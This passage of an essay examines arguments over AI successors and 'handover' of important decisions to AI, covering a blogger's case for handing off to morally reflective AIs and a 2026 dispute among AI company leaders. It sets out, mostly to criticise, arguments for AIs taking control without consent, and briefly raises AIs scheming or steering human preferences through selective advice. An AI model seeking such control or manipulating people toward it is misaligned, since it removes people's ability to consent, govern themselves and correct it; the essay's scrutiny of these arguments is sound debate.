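Few people have thought for long about AI successors, so one might prefer to go by their idealised preferences. Schubert and colleagues' results suggest a little reflection can matter a great deal. A short text about the long-term consequences doubled the share of British participants who minded most about the lost human future, and people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to give that answer. But *Beliefs about the end of humanity* found that reasoned arguments did little to change how important people thought it was to prevent extinction. It is hard to tell from these results where fuller reflection would lead.

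In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues for AI rule partly from idealised preferences. Someone about to drink a liquid without knowing it is poisoned has a reason not to, because they would not want to drink it if they knew more. In the same way, the blogger argues, if people would want a very different future after ideal reflection, they have a reason to bring it about now.

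The drinker, however, already wants to stay alive, and the information only shows how to do that. Someone who hopes for human grandchildren might have different hopes after studying philosophy for a long time, and it is less obvious why those later hopes should guide the earlier person.

If there are moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that are very good at philosophy to find them and act on them. If there are none, the AIs should follow a compromise between the views that people would reach on reflection. Suppose that, on reflection, half of humanity would hold the total view, 30 per cent a person-affecting view, and 20 per cent the view that a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above a certain level. The AIs would then decide like a parliament with seats in those proportions. Between H and S, the first group would vote for S and the second for H. The third group's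 vote would depend on how good each individual life was, which cannot be worked out from the totals, but even if they all voted for H, it could at most tie with S.

A parliament might prefer a bargain to a vote. The essay suggests one in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. That would satisfy many people who want humankind to continue, because few of them have plans that involve distant galaxies. It would also make the choice between H and S less stark, as long as the AIs kept to the bargain once they were much stronger than humans.

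Idealised preferences work better as evidence than as consent. If a patient refuses an operation that she would agree to if she understood it better, she has still refused it, and the surgeon should explain it to her before doing anything. Similarly, if humankind's idealised self would welcome AI successors, that may be a good reason to try to persuade people, but it doesn't give anyone permission to go ahead without their agreement.

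By the time people had to decide about AI successors, they would probably be getting much of their information from AIs, including some that might succeed them. An adviser can change what people want without lying, by choosing which facts to mention or by being good company. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that once people have some assurance that AIs are good at philosophy, they ask those AIs whether the values the AIs have reached are objectively right. Surveys of professional philosophers could help provide that assurance. But an AI that is good at philosophy could still be dishonest, and one that stands to inherit the universe has a stake in the answer.

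The essay calls for strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and suggests requiring several AIs to agree. Agreement would be more reassuring if the AIs were independent, but systems trained on much the same writing may share mistakes. It would also help to know whether the process could have ended in refusal. Researchers could test this by describing clearly bad successors to some of the people who reflected with an AI's help and seeing whether they refuse them.

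### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

Much of the public argument in late 2026 was about a milder prospect, called handover or handoff, in which humans live on but AIs make the important decisions. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) distinguishes handover from successionism. She thinks successionism is uncommon, although she had overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. She found handover much more popular. Her main example is Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction "for itself and for humanity".

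Handover could score well on either of the sums above, since both existing and later humans might live better under wise AIs than under their own governments. But they would lose their say in how they are governed, so the dispute is largely about whether people's wish to govern themselves matters apart from its effect on their welfare.

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that preferences about replacement matter much to the value of a future. AIs could be more virtuous than people, much more intelligent and far quicker, and they might avoid moral disasters that humans would drift into, such as neglecting the suffering of digital minds. If such minds vastly outnumbered humans, billions of them might benefit for every human who lost influence. The essay compares handing control to AIs to electing representatives, and notes that few people object to denying children the vote. It also suggests that simply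 giving digital minds political rights could hand them control, because they would soon be the majority.

These comparisons leave out that voters can dismiss their representatives and that children grow up and get the vote. A handover to AIs might allow neither. Giving digital minds the vote would also make for a strange kind of democracy if whoever owned the most computers could produce the most voters. The essay calls for regulating the creation of new AIs, and this would be one of the best reasons to do so.

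Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, attacked the idea of handover in a lecture at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes growing control of companies and governing bodies. He added that people agreed only that this future was inevitable, not that it was good. OpenAI later published a version of the lecture, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his personal view. If he is right about his colleagues, they agree on a forecast, which is neither evidence that handover would be good nor consent to it. An engineer at a large AI company similarly told Teslo that handover was not the outcome he preferred, but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrived.

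On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that, according to unnamed people, some employees of the AI company Anthropic had come to think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that he wanted to leave decisions to AI when lives and safety depend on them. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that nobody should accept a handover of society.

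Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints in full. He called governance by AI a terrible idea. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it produces better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts that it does, but even if it did, he thinks society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thinks the same argument applies word for word to AI.

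This claim is about consent, and it conflicts with the view that only the quality of decisions matters. Showing that AIs would decide better cannot address it, just as showing that new houses would be better cannot address villagers' refusal to sell.

Amodei distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he thinks more automation is often desirable. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds the two increasingly hard to separate. For example, Mills reports that Amodei suggested in 2024 that superintelligent systems in one possible future economy might distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people. Amodei added that this could derive from human values, but an AI that set people's incomes would still be doing something closer to governing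 than to performing a particular task.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what the companies' leaders really believe. Mills's account of opinion within Anthropic comes from people she does not name, and the company's loudest critics run competing firms. Amodei had good reason to disown an unpopular idea. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. That is one observer's impression, and she says she had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier.

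Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. Five days later, OpenAI's leaders published *People must remain in control of the future*, which goes somewhat beyond a slogan by giving human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would address a weakness in promises of human control, since people may not be able to take back decisions from a far more capable system.

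Whether people can reverse a decision also affects what they can consent to. Teslo finds it hard to see how a handover would involve the consent of most of humanity. An elected government could plausibly authorise AIs to run a power grid or a health service, because a later government could end the arrangement. No vote could give a permanent handover the same authority, because most of the people it would bind have not been born.
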